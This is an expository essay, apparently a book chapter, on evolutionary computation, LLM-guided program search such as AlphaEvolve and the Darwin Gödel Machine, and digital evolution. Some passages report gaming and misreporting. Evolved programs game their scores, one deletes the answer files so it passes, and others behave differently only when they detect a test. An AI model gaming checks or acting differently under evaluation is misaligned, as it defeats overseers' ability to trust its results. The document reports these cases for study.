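The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs (*Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*, 2024), which is 800 megabytes at two bits each. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that listing the connections in the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes. That is more than 150,000 times what the genome can hold, or about 2.5 million times if only the roughly 49 megabytes that selection preserves can be used.

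The genome of the nematode *C. elegans* could in principle list every connection between its neurons, since its 302 neurons have about 91,000 possible connections and its genome can hold 200 million bits. A human genome has to contain rules for growing a brain instead, and the brain has to learn the rest.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck" and argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, not from clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse fostered by another of these species still digs like its biological parents.

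Zador compares two species that are equally capable as adults. One has 98% of its adult ability at birth, while the other has 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. The first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and it can reproduce sooner. Learning is worth the delay when it leads to better adult performance, as it does if the environment changes within a lifetime. An animal can inherit a tendency to look for fruit trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

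The bottleneck rules out a complete list of connections in the genome. It doesn't show how much useful structure the genome supplies, because a short rule can produce either a very capable network or a useless one. Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much ability could fit into a small artificial genome. They gave every neuron in a network a binary label. A second, much smaller network, the genome, took the labels of two neurons and gave the weight between them, much as in HyperNEAT. Training repeated a cycle:

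1. Train the large network briefly on the task.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's weights.
3. Rebuild the large network from the small one, and start again.

For recognizing handwritten digits, the genome had 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer than the large network's 636,010. The network rebuilt from this genome scored 94% before any further training, while a normally trained network scored 98%. A genome of 613 parameters gave 79%. On a harder task with colour photographs, a genome 92 times smaller than the network gave 76%, compared with 89% after full training.

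The evidence is mixed on whether a small genome keeps only what is generally useful, as Shuvaev and colleagues had hoped. A network rebuilt from the digit genome learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. The genome from the photographs did better, helping a network learn house numbers as much as copying all the original weights did.

In one experiment, simulated cheetahs earned rewards for moving forward. Ordinary training often produced cheetahs that tumbled on their heads or slid on their backs. Cheetahs whose networks were rebuilt from a genome about a fifth the size of the network ran normally, and they adapted faster when gravity increased by half. The genome may have been too small to encode strange ways of moving that worked in only one environment.

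Gradient descent trained both networks, so none of this involved natural selection. The weights the large network learned also went back into the genome, whereas animals don't write what they learn into their DNA. The experiments show that small genomes can encode these abilities, but not that random mutation would find them. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the results to recurrent networks, whose outputs feed back in as inputs, and leaves evolving the genome to future work.

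*Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes how Stöckl, Lang and Maass used evolution strategies to set the probability that neurons of one type connect to neurons of another. The resulting networks could control movement without any learning. But according to *Complex computation from developmental priors*, researchers have not yet managed to discover powerful architectures systematically with neuroevolution.

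### Brain architectures and what they let evolve

The structure of an animal's nervous system also affects which mutations are useful. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, propose that nervous systems went through five structural changes that had this effect. They compare these changes to the major evolutionary transitions, such as the origin of chromosomes, which changed how organisms store and pass on hereditary information.

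| Architecture | Example | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralized: a net of nerves without a brain | Hydra | Fast coordination of a larger body |
| Centralized: a brain collects information and sends out commands | Flatworm | Complex bodies with limbs, and learning that combines several senses |
| Recurrent: outputs loop back to earlier stages | Insects | Working memory, and learning about events some time apart |
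| Laminated: many loops run in parallel and interact | Vertebrates, octopuses | Predicting the results of actions over different timescales |
| Reflective: the brain can represent and change its own control of information | Humans | Learning new ways to solve problems, and efficient use of symbolic language |

Selection can't favour a change for its usefulness to distant descendants, so Barron and colleagues suggest that each architecture spread because it did an existing job more efficiently. Connecting ten parts of a body directly to one another takes 45 links, for example, while connecting them to a central brain takes ten. Recurrent loops can reuse the same neurons at successive moments, which saves the energy that extra layers would need. An animal with the new architecture might at first do nothing its parents couldn't, but its descendants could evolve abilities that were previously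 out of reach.

A laminated brain has another advantage, similar to that of gene duplication. Several pathways can contribute to the same task, so one can take on a new function while the others continue to perform the old one.

Barron and colleagues admit that their explanations are speculative, since brains don't fossilize. They also don't regard the five architectures as a ladder of progress, because each has drawbacks. An animal with a central brain is much easier to disable than a hydra, and recurrent networks are harder to train. They cite evidence that nervous systems evolved at least twice. If that is right, neurons may have needed less luck to evolve than Shulman and Bostrom assumed.

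Barron and colleagues disagree somewhat with Zador about the last step, to human brains. Zador sees no evidence that human brains use any fundamental neurobiological principle that mice lack, and he thinks language and reason may have been relatively easy to evolve once the rest was in place. Barron and colleagues think humans have an architecture of their own, although the same kinds of neurons could have produced it. An engineer wouldn't have to wait for that architecture to evolve, since ordinary computers can already store and modify their own programs, but knowing what to modify is harder.

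## Language models as the source of mutations

Language models are fairly good at picking what to change in a program, because they have learned from a huge amount of human-written code. In the last few years, researchers have used them to write the mutations in evolutionary algorithms. The rest of the algorithm works much as it did with the five-bit strings.

A random mutation copies, deletes or swaps a piece of code regardless of what the program does. A language model reads the program and its score, then proposes a change meant to raise it. The change can be dozens of lines long and still work, and it can use techniques that programmers developed decades ago. Turing hoped that an experimenter would choose mutations in a similar way.

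Learning from what people usually do can also limit a language model's search. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) describes a search over designs for image-recognition networks. When the language model did less of the planning, the designs improved more slowly at first but gained more later, because the model's existing biases no longer constrained the search.

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the best-known system of this kind, which they built at Google DeepMind. One of its tasks was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. People supply a simple starting program, mark the parts that may change, and write the code that scores the results. The system then repeats a cycle:

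1. Pick a parent program from the database, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
2. Put these programs and their scores into a prompt, with instructions and any useful background.
3. Ask a language model for an edit, which it writes as lines to find and lines to replace them with.
4. Apply the edit to the parent to make a child program.
5. Run the child, check that its circles fit, and add up their radii. If testing is slow, the system tries small tests first and drops programs that do badly.
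6. Store the child and its score in the database, where it may become a parent.

The database is designed to keep different kinds of good program, so that one early success doesn't replace all the others. The five-bit search had no such protection and lost both strings that ended in 1.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve and its successors

Google DeepMind had already used this approach in FunSearch, published in 2023. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small language model. Larger models didn't help. AlphaEvolve evolves programs of up to hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples, and does better with better language models. Much else changed between the two systems, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But because AlphaEvolve needed fewer samples, Novikov and colleagues could use around 100 hours of computing to test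 a single program.

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications. It works for complex numbers. The method taught in school takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 × 4 matrix can be split into four 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method on the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve also improved on the best known methods for 13 other sizes of matrix.

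On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Some improvements were very small. The total radius of the 26 circles, for example, rose from 2.6340 to 2.6358. Google also used the system on its own infrastructure, where it found a better way to schedule work in data centres and sped up the training of the language model that AlphaEvolve uses.

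Many later systems try to get similar results with fewer attempts. According to *The Little Scientist* (2026), ShinkaEvolve has found record solutions to several tasks with as few as 150 samples. Other systems do more work before each mutation. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) introduces DeepEvolve, which searches the scientific literature for ideas before it writes code. The paper reports clear gains over evolution alone. The system in *The Little Scientist* has to predict why a change should help before trying it. It can't run as many attempts in parallel, because each depends on the result of the last.

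### Evolution against repeated sampling

If a language model can write a good program in one attempt, it may be enough to ask it many times and keep the best answer. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple alternatives on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, spending $20 per problem on each method. One alternative asks the model for programs independently and keeps the best. The other also shows the model some earlier programs, picked at random from those that ran without error, regardless of score.

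Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling with random earlier programs did so on six. The second method has variation and heredity but almost no selection until the final choice, so its success suggests that selection contributed little. The evidence isn't strong, since Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. AlphaEvolve also did far better than all three methods on one problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. It found 593, while the best of the others found 438, though AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert help.

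The way people set up a problem often mattered more than the search method. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound in the uncertainty inequality problem from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to search a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482. As with AutoML-Zero, which couldn't represent convolution, the encoding limited what any amount of selection could find. Expert advice in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result for the circles in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains such advice, but in only one of three with a plain prompt.

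Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, analysing 600 runs across three evolutionary systems and five tasks. Researchers usually give evolution and independent sampling the same number of programs, but evolution then uses more computation because its prompts contain the parent and other earlier programs. Each evolved program used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. With the same number of tokens, sampling gets nearly six times as many attempts.

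The table gives evolution's lead over independent sampling, as a range across the three systems.

| Task | Same number of programs | Same number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 31–33% | 23–28% |
| Sending data between cloud regions | 2–6% | −1–5% |
| Packing circles in a square | 2–4% | 1–4% |
| Scheduling database transactions | 3–4% | 2–4% |
| Scheduling requests to language models | 0% | 0% |

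(These figures leave out programs that Oved and colleagues caught gaming the score. One of them had made evolution look five times as good as sampling.)

Evolution was clearly worthwhile only on the Heilbronn problem, which asks how to arrange points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. There, small edits to a good program kept producing better ones, while on the other tasks writing a new program worked nearly as well. The comparison probably underestimates evolution's leads over sampling, because it stopped when evolution was still improving and sampling had mostly levelled off. Even so, evolution had a much clearer advantage over random search in AutoML-Zero, where no language model wrote the programs and the first attempts left more room for selection to improve them.

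### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve evolves programs that solve some outside problem, while the system that edits them stays the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves the editing system itself. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible to find, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test of whether the change is an improvement.

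Each member of the population is a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, run commands and edit code. Offspring inherit the agent's Python code, which includes its tools, its instructions to the language model, and the order in which it does things. They can't change the language model, the tests, or the rules for choosing parents. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.

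The chance that an agent becomes a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solves a fifth of them and has no children gets 0.047, so it is still chosen about half as often. Weak agents therefore keep some chance of founding a successful line.

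A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then writes that improvement into its own code to create a child. The child attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and the most promising children attempt another 140. The archive keeps every child that can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Only 51.3% of the children on the main benchmark could still do so, which shows that even directed mutations can destroy this ability.

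Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains real problems reported in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. The best agent on SWE-bench Verified could view selected lines of a file, replace specific text, try again if its first solution was empty or changed only the tests, and have a language model choose among several solutions. These are sensible features that a human engineer might have added. The table compares the full system with versions that lack some part of it.

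| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before evolution | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Only the newest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The original agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The version in the second row selected agents only for still being able to edit code, and it made almost no progress. Always breeding from the best agent lost much of the gain, because some of the final winner's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. The third row tests self-improvement by not letting the improved agents do the editing, and that version still gained 19 of the full method's 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

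The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the full system cost more to run. Its run on SWE-bench Verified took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while the versions in the second and third rows cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues also didn't compare it with repeated sampling, which means making many independent changes to the original agent and keeping the best. The omission matters because Gideoni and colleagues found no clear difference between sampling and ShinkaEvolve for designing agents for competition mathematics. Both did worse than asking the language model several times and taking the most common answer.

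The 38.0% on Polyglot also overstates the result. Choosing the best of many agents on 50 tasks favours lucky ones. On the full benchmark, the winner scored 30.7%, up from 14.2%. On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the best agent was about level with OpenHands, a human-designed open-source agent that scored 51.0%.

People chose both benchmarks, and one of them, SWE-bench Verified, turned out to have serious flaws. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, and frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September. The improvement from 20% to 50% is probably still meaningful, because the language model and the benchmark were the same before and after, but the scores are a poor measure of how well the agent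 would do on new software. The o1 model also saw the official tests for the failed tasks when it proposed improvements. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the changes and found no sign that agents had memorized the answers.

Better evidence comes from testing the evolved agents in new conditions. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9% on Polyglot, up from the original agent's 14.2%, although it was never tested on Polyglot during evolution. When Zhang and colleagues gave it a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 19.0% for the original agent with the same model. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot scored only about one percentage point higher on that benchmark than the original agent when they were compared on each of two Claude models. Its improvements may have mostly helped it use o3-mini, the model it evolved with.

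A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, instead chooses parents by scoring each agent on a measure based on all its descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). The aim is to select for evolvability, since an agent that solves fewer tasks today may have better offspring.

### Lamarckian inheritance and merged models

Software can easily inherit characteristics that its ancestors acquired, in the way the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck wrongly thought a blacksmith's children would inherit his strong arms. When an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine fails a task, the fix goes into the code that its descendants inherit. AlphaEvolve's language model, by contrast, does not change during a run, and all the progress is stored in the database of programs. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts this approach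 with TTT-Discover, which also adjusts the model's weights to suit the problem.

Neural networks can inherit learning directly, because copying a network's weights copies everything it has learned. In population-based training, several networks learn by gradient descent at the same time, and altered copies of the better ones regularly replace the worse ones.

Merging creates a model from two trained parents. The simplest way is to average their weights, so that if a weight is 0.2 in one parent and 0.6 in the other, it is 0.4 in the child. The merged model can combine some of the skills of both without further training. Averaging usually requires both parents to come from the same original model, because otherwise the same weight may have quite different functions in each. NEAT's serial numbers solve a similar problem in crossover. Merging takes little compute, but gradient descent still has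 to train the parents first.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, explore how much faster evolution might be if it could use learning in this way. They compare three kinds of evolution in a mathematical model. Every generation, the world is in one of two states, and only individuals who picked the action that suits that state have offspring. Each individual inherits a probability of picking the first action. If the first state occurs 60% of the time, the population grows fastest in the long run when 60% of its members pick the first action. If they all picked it, the population would die out the first time the second state occurred.

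Now suppose that the first state used to occur 40% of the time and suddenly starts to occur 60% of the time. One individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour. Lo and Zhao measure how many generations it takes to remove 99% of the growth lost to poor adaptation:

- **Darwinian evolution** takes about 145 generations. Behaviour is fixed at birth, so the population has to wait for the rare, well-adapted lineage to take over. That lineage has a growth advantage of about 8% per generation, and it needs over 100 generations just to become common.
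- **Lamarckian evolution** takes about 22. Each generation, everyone else closes a tenth of the remaining gap and passes on the result. The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so the gap has to shrink to a tenth of its original size, and 0.9²² is about 0.1.
- **Agent-directed evolution** takes about 6 if each agent first tries one random variant of itself that closes up to half the gap, and about 4 if it tries ten and keeps the best.

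Much of this ranking comes from the model's assumptions. In the model, every variant moves in the right direction, whereas nearly half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's children couldn't edit code. The Darwinian population has no mutation, so it would never adapt without that one individual in 10,000. If learning closed less than about 7.8% of the gap per generation, Darwinian evolution would eventually be faster than Lamarckian. The model also measures speed in generations, so trying ten variants looks better than trying one even if it takes far more computation.

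A more robust result is that if the evaluator wrongly rewards a probability of 55% when the best is 60%, the agents move quickly to 55% and stay there. Trying more variants only gets them there sooner. Natural selection still favours the lineage at 60%, because it acts on actual offspring and not on the evaluator's scores. But the advantage is now only about 0.5% per generation, so a lineage that starts at one in 10,000 needs roughly 1,800 generations to become common.

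### Evolution or engineering?

These systems show that variation, heredity and selection can produce useful new programs, including some that people had failed to find for decades. They provide much less evidence about whether evolution could produce intelligence, because the language model that generates the mutations already has a good deal of it, acquired through gradient descent on text and code that people wrote. The program that found the 48-multiplication method also used gradient descent, since AlphaEvolve produced it by evolving improvements to a standard gradient-based algorithm.

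In Hannun's terms, a language model is an enormous assumption that greatly reduces computing time. That is a good reason to use one, but it doesn't lower the estimates of what it would take to evolve intelligence from simple beginnings, because those estimates are for a search that starts without such a model.

Selection still helps on some tasks. It improved results on the Heilbronn problem by about a quarter, and the Darwin Gödel Machine made almost no progress without it. It seems to help most when a good solution needs many successive improvements and the test can detect each one. For most of the other tasks, spending the same money on asking the language model again would work about as well.

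A stronger case for evolution would be a lineage that improved its own source of mutations. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this only in part, because its agents can change how they use a language model but not the model itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents could rewrite their own training code and train new models, but they left this out because it would take too much computation.

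## What selection rewards, and why digital ecosystems stop producing novelty

The Darwin Gödel Machine made less progress when it built new agents only from its best one, because some of the final winner's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. Search is harder still on what researchers call deceptive problems, where nearly every change that raises the score leads away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare these problems to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out. To escape, you have to push your fingers further in first, which looks like a step backwards.

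### Searching for novelty

Lehman and Stanley tested this with simulated robots in a maze. NEAT evolved the small neural network that steered each robot, and a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal. Some dead ends ran close to the goal, on the wrong side of a wall. A robot stuck in one scored well, while the route to the goal passed through places that scored worse.

Novelty search keeps the algorithm and changes the score. Lehman and Stanley defined a robot's behaviour as the place where it finished, and its novelty as

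(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ)/k

where the d's are the squared distances to the k nearest finishing places of other robots, including an archive of earlier ones. A robot that finishes in a crowded dead end scores low. One that finishes somewhere new scores high, even if it is further from the goal. The goal has no effect on who reproduces, and the program only checks whether a robot has reached it.

| Maze | Selecting for closeness to the goal | Selecting at random | Selecting for novelty |
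|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 21 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | not tried | 5 of 100 |

In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal was no better than selecting at random. Even in the medium maze, it took about three times as many trials as novelty search.

The last row shows the main weakness of novelty search. With the outer walls gone, a robot could always finish somewhere new by wandering off in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about mazes.

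Lehman and Stanley also tried a two-legged robot, which is harder to control. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for robots selected for distance. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best one selected for distance walked 6.8 metres. This is probably because early attempts at a swinging step usually end in a fall, so selecting for distance eliminates them.

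These experiments show that a sensible score can be worse than none. But Lehman and Stanley built the mazes to be deceptive, and they chose a description of behaviour that suited the task. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Nobody knows which behaviours to compare in a search for general intelligence, and a program can be different in endless uninteresting ways, as a robot could outside the maze.

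People can sometimes judge for themselves what is interesting. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* describes Picbreeder, where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they found interesting. The same algorithm couldn't find those pictures again when researchers made them its target.

### Scoring well without doing the job

A deceptive score is still highest for the right answer, but some other scores are highest for a result nobody wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of unexpected results from researchers who work with evolving programs, and many of these accounts involve scores of this second kind.

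In 1994, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and brains of simulated creatures made of blocks. He wanted them to walk, so he scored their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some did somersaults to travel further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving the code. In one experiment, it scored each candidate program by comparing the output with correct answers stored in text files. Programs that plainly didn't work suddenly got perfect scores, because one candidate had deleted the answer files and the scoring code gave every program full marks when there was nothing to compare.

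In a third case, Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs coped with high mutation rates, and he didn't want them to evolve faster copying in the meantime. His system tested each mutant separately and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. Programs evolved to perform the tasks that raised their copying speed only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by comparing each program with its ancestors in the main environment.

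The collection can't show how common such cases are, because Lehman and colleagues chose the most striking of 90 submissions. But they think the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers intended to select and what they actually selected. In most of these cases, someone noticed the mismatch because the result was absurd. It would be harder to notice in a search for intelligence, where a program that had only learned the test might look much like one that understood the subject.

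### Why nature seldom selects for intelligence

Natural selection favors a cleverer animal only if its intelligence brings enough extra food, safety or mates to make up for the resources its brain uses.

The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight and uses about 20% of the energy the body burns at rest. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the brain uses over 40% of a child's total energy at about age five, when the body grows unusually slowly.

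Breeding experiments have found similar tradeoffs in other animals. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred guppies for large or small brains, and after two generations the groups' brain sizes differed by about 9%. Large-brained females did better at a numerical learning task, but large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer young. In fruit flies, Joep Burger and colleagues (2008) found that lines bred to learn better had lifespans about 15% shorter.

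Learning also takes time, and an animal may die before it pays off. Suppose that an animal can breed immediately using inherited behaviour and have one offspring per day, or spend 30 days learning and then have 1.2 per day. If its chance of dying is 1% per day, it can expect to live about 100 more days, so inherited behaviour gives it about 100 offspring. The learner has a 74% chance of surviving the first 30 days and would then have about 120 offspring, for an average of 89. If the chance of dying is only 0.1% per day, the totals are 1,000 for inherited behaviour and 1,164 for learning. (Even this is generous to the learner, because offspring born earlier can start breeding earlier.)

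So selection should favor intelligence mostly in animals with long lives, and especially in those whose parents feed and protect them while they learn. Elephants, crows and people fit this pattern well. Octopuses are an exception. Most live only a year or two and get no help from their parents, so a large nervous system must be able to raise fitness in other ways too. But for most species most of the time, the covariance in the Price equation between intelligence and number of offspring is probably zero or negative.

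### Survival as the only goal

Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, removed the score and made reproduction depend on survival. Each program played a game, and the longer it stayed alive, the more chances it had to copy itself into an empty neighbouring cell. In Pong, a program died if it let the ball past. The most successful strategy was to keep the paddle where the opponent always returned the ball, so the game never ended. In Space Invaders, programs shot every alien but one and then dodged its fire, because killing the last alien would have ended the game.

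In a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, a program that never dropped the pole appeared after about 300 organisms. Its copies soon filled all 32 cells. Nothing died after that, so no cells opened up for new organisms and evolution stopped.

The programs in Thomas Ray's Tierra had no game to play. Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that could copy itself, and ran it in a shared block of computer memory. The program found its beginning and end by searching for short marker patterns, reserved a space of the right size, copied itself there one instruction at a time, and released the copy as a separate program with its own share of processor time. Random errors changed some of the instructions. When the memory was nearly full, the system deleted programs, generally starting with the oldest. Programs could read and run one another's code but not overwrite it.

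Parasites could arise from a single mutation that turned a marker in the middle of the program into a copy of the end marker. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, leaving out the copying routine. The short version couldn't reproduce alone, but when it called the copying routine, the system searched nearby memory for the matching marker and often found it in a neighbour's code. The neighbour's routine then copied the parasite, which took less time than copying an 80-instruction program.

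Parasites spread until there were too few full-length programs to rely on. Then resistant hosts became common, followed by hyperparasites. When a parasite ran a hyperparasite's code, the hyperparasite used the parasite's processor time to copy itself. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions symbiosis as another result.

Ray designed none of these relationships. Each new kind of program changed what the others needed to survive, which a fixed score can't do. Still, *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) calls Tierra's dynamics "limited but interesting". Shorter programs copied themselves faster, and programs gained little from any computation beyond copying.

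### Avida and POET

Avida, which Ofria helped to develop, is similar to Tierra but also rewards computation. Programs that perform logical operations on numbers they receive get more processor time, so they copy themselves faster.

Richard Lenski, Ofria and two colleagues used Avida in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003) to study how a complicated ability evolves. The ability was EQU, which compares two strings of bits and returns a 1 wherever they match. The only logical instruction available was NAND, which returns a 0 if both bits are 1 and a 1 otherwise, and EQU takes at least five NANDs. Eight simpler functions also earned rewards. The easiest doubled a program's speed, the hardest multiplied it by 16, and EQU multiplied it by 32. The first program could copy itself but perform none of the nine functions.

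EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. It never evolved in 50 control populations where EQU was rewarded as usual but simpler functions were not. The programs that first performed EQU differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but they also depended on many earlier mutations, some of which had been harmful when they appeared.

This is one of the clearest experiments on how selection builds something complex. Its lesson is somewhat hard for engineers to use, because Lenski and colleagues knew which simpler functions to reward, and nobody has a comparable list for intelligence.

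POET, which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2019, tried to generate the easier tasks automatically. It started with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground. The program regularly made altered versions of its obstacle courses, adding gaps, stumps or rougher ground, and kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. An evolution strategy trained one walker on each course. If a walker from another course did better, it replaced the one trained there.

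These transfers helped in unexpected ways. One walker got stuck with a kneeling gait on flat ground. A copy that moved to a course with stumps learned to stand up, and after returning to flat ground it walked better than the original. POET also produced walkers that could solve the hardest courses, which evolution strategies couldn't solve when training started on them directly. However, POET's walkers never did anything except cross two-dimensional terrain.

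### Replicators from random code

People wrote the first self-copying program for both Tierra and Avida. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started instead with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes. Each string was a program in a small language in which ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. The system did not score the programs. It picked two at random, joined them end to end, ran the result, and split it back into two. The instructions could change any byte in either program, so a program could copy itself over its partner.

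In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected this partly with a text compressor, because a soup full of copies compresses well but still contains more structure than a repeated letter. They got similar results with several other languages, including the instruction set of the Z80, a 1970s processor. No replicators appeared with SUBLEQ, a minimal language. The shortest known replicators in languages of that type are much longer.

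They concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. A team that includes two of the original researchers has since challenged this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test that recognizes a replicator as soon as it appears, even if it never spreads. The soup had to produce about 5 million programs, on average, before one was a replicator. Generating strings completely at random took 29 million, which seems to support the original claim. But when half the bytes were instructions, random strings took only 450,000. Adding one useful number to the instructions reduced this to 94,000. (That is about 53 times fewer than the soup needed. Knierim and colleagues say 25 times, apparently because they counted the soup's interactions, each of which produces two programs.)

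Random strings are much more varied than a soup that changes gradually, so Knierim and colleagues also tried changing only one byte in 200 at a time. With the best mix of bytes, finding a replicator took 1.9 million programs, still fewer than the soup needed. A replicator needed interactions between programs to spread, but it could appear without them.

These replicators therefore seem to arise mostly by luck, and the odds are quite good because of the language people chose. The experiments show that evolution can start without a hand-written ancestor, but they don't show how likely this is in chemistry or in ordinary software.

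### Replication and problem solving together

In the 2024 soup, programs gained only by copying themselves. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) also gave programs polynomials to calculate. They divided 524,288 random 32-byte programs, written in Z80 instructions, among 32 niches, each with its own polynomial, such as x² + 3. The Z80 can't multiply directly, so the harder polynomials require loops of additions.

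In each round, the system gave a program three values of x. If all its answers were right, its chance of interacting with another program rose from 30% to as much as 100%, minus a penalty for the number of steps it used. Interactions worked as they had in the earlier soup. A program that solved its polynomial but couldn't copy itself only got more chances to run, and a replicator eventually overwrote it.

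Replication and problem solving evolved together, but the first successful replicators left no room for problem solving. They filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Later replicators used a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. They needed only a few bytes for copying, so the rest could hold code for the polynomial. These compact replicators eventually took over even without tasks, since mutations damaged them less often, but they did so faster when solving tasks brought an advantage. As with large brains, the ability to compute spread only when it didn't interfere too much with reproduction.

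In a minority of runs, the penalty for using many steps also led to the evolution of programs that stopped early only when they were being tested. These programs relied on one of the processor's registers, which held x during the test but always held zero during an interaction. Ofria's programs had evolved a similar dependence on test inputs.

Besides random bytes, Cicala and colleagues supplied the processor, its block-copy instruction, the polynomials, the tests, the rewards, the mutation rate, the niches and the rules for moving between them. They left the copying program and the method of solving each task to evolution. When they built in perfect copying as well, the system solved more of the hard tasks. So although emergent replication is interesting as a model of early life, it is so far a handicap for an engineer who wants solutions.

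### Measuring open-endedness

Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, quotes a definition under which evolution is open-ended if it keeps producing new kinds of organism instead of settling into a state where nothing fundamentally new appears. He notes that existing simulations reach a point of diminishing returns.

This definition is hard to turn into a number. Researchers don't even agree on whether continual novelty is enough or whether complexity must also be able to grow without limit, according to López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2026) in *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks*.

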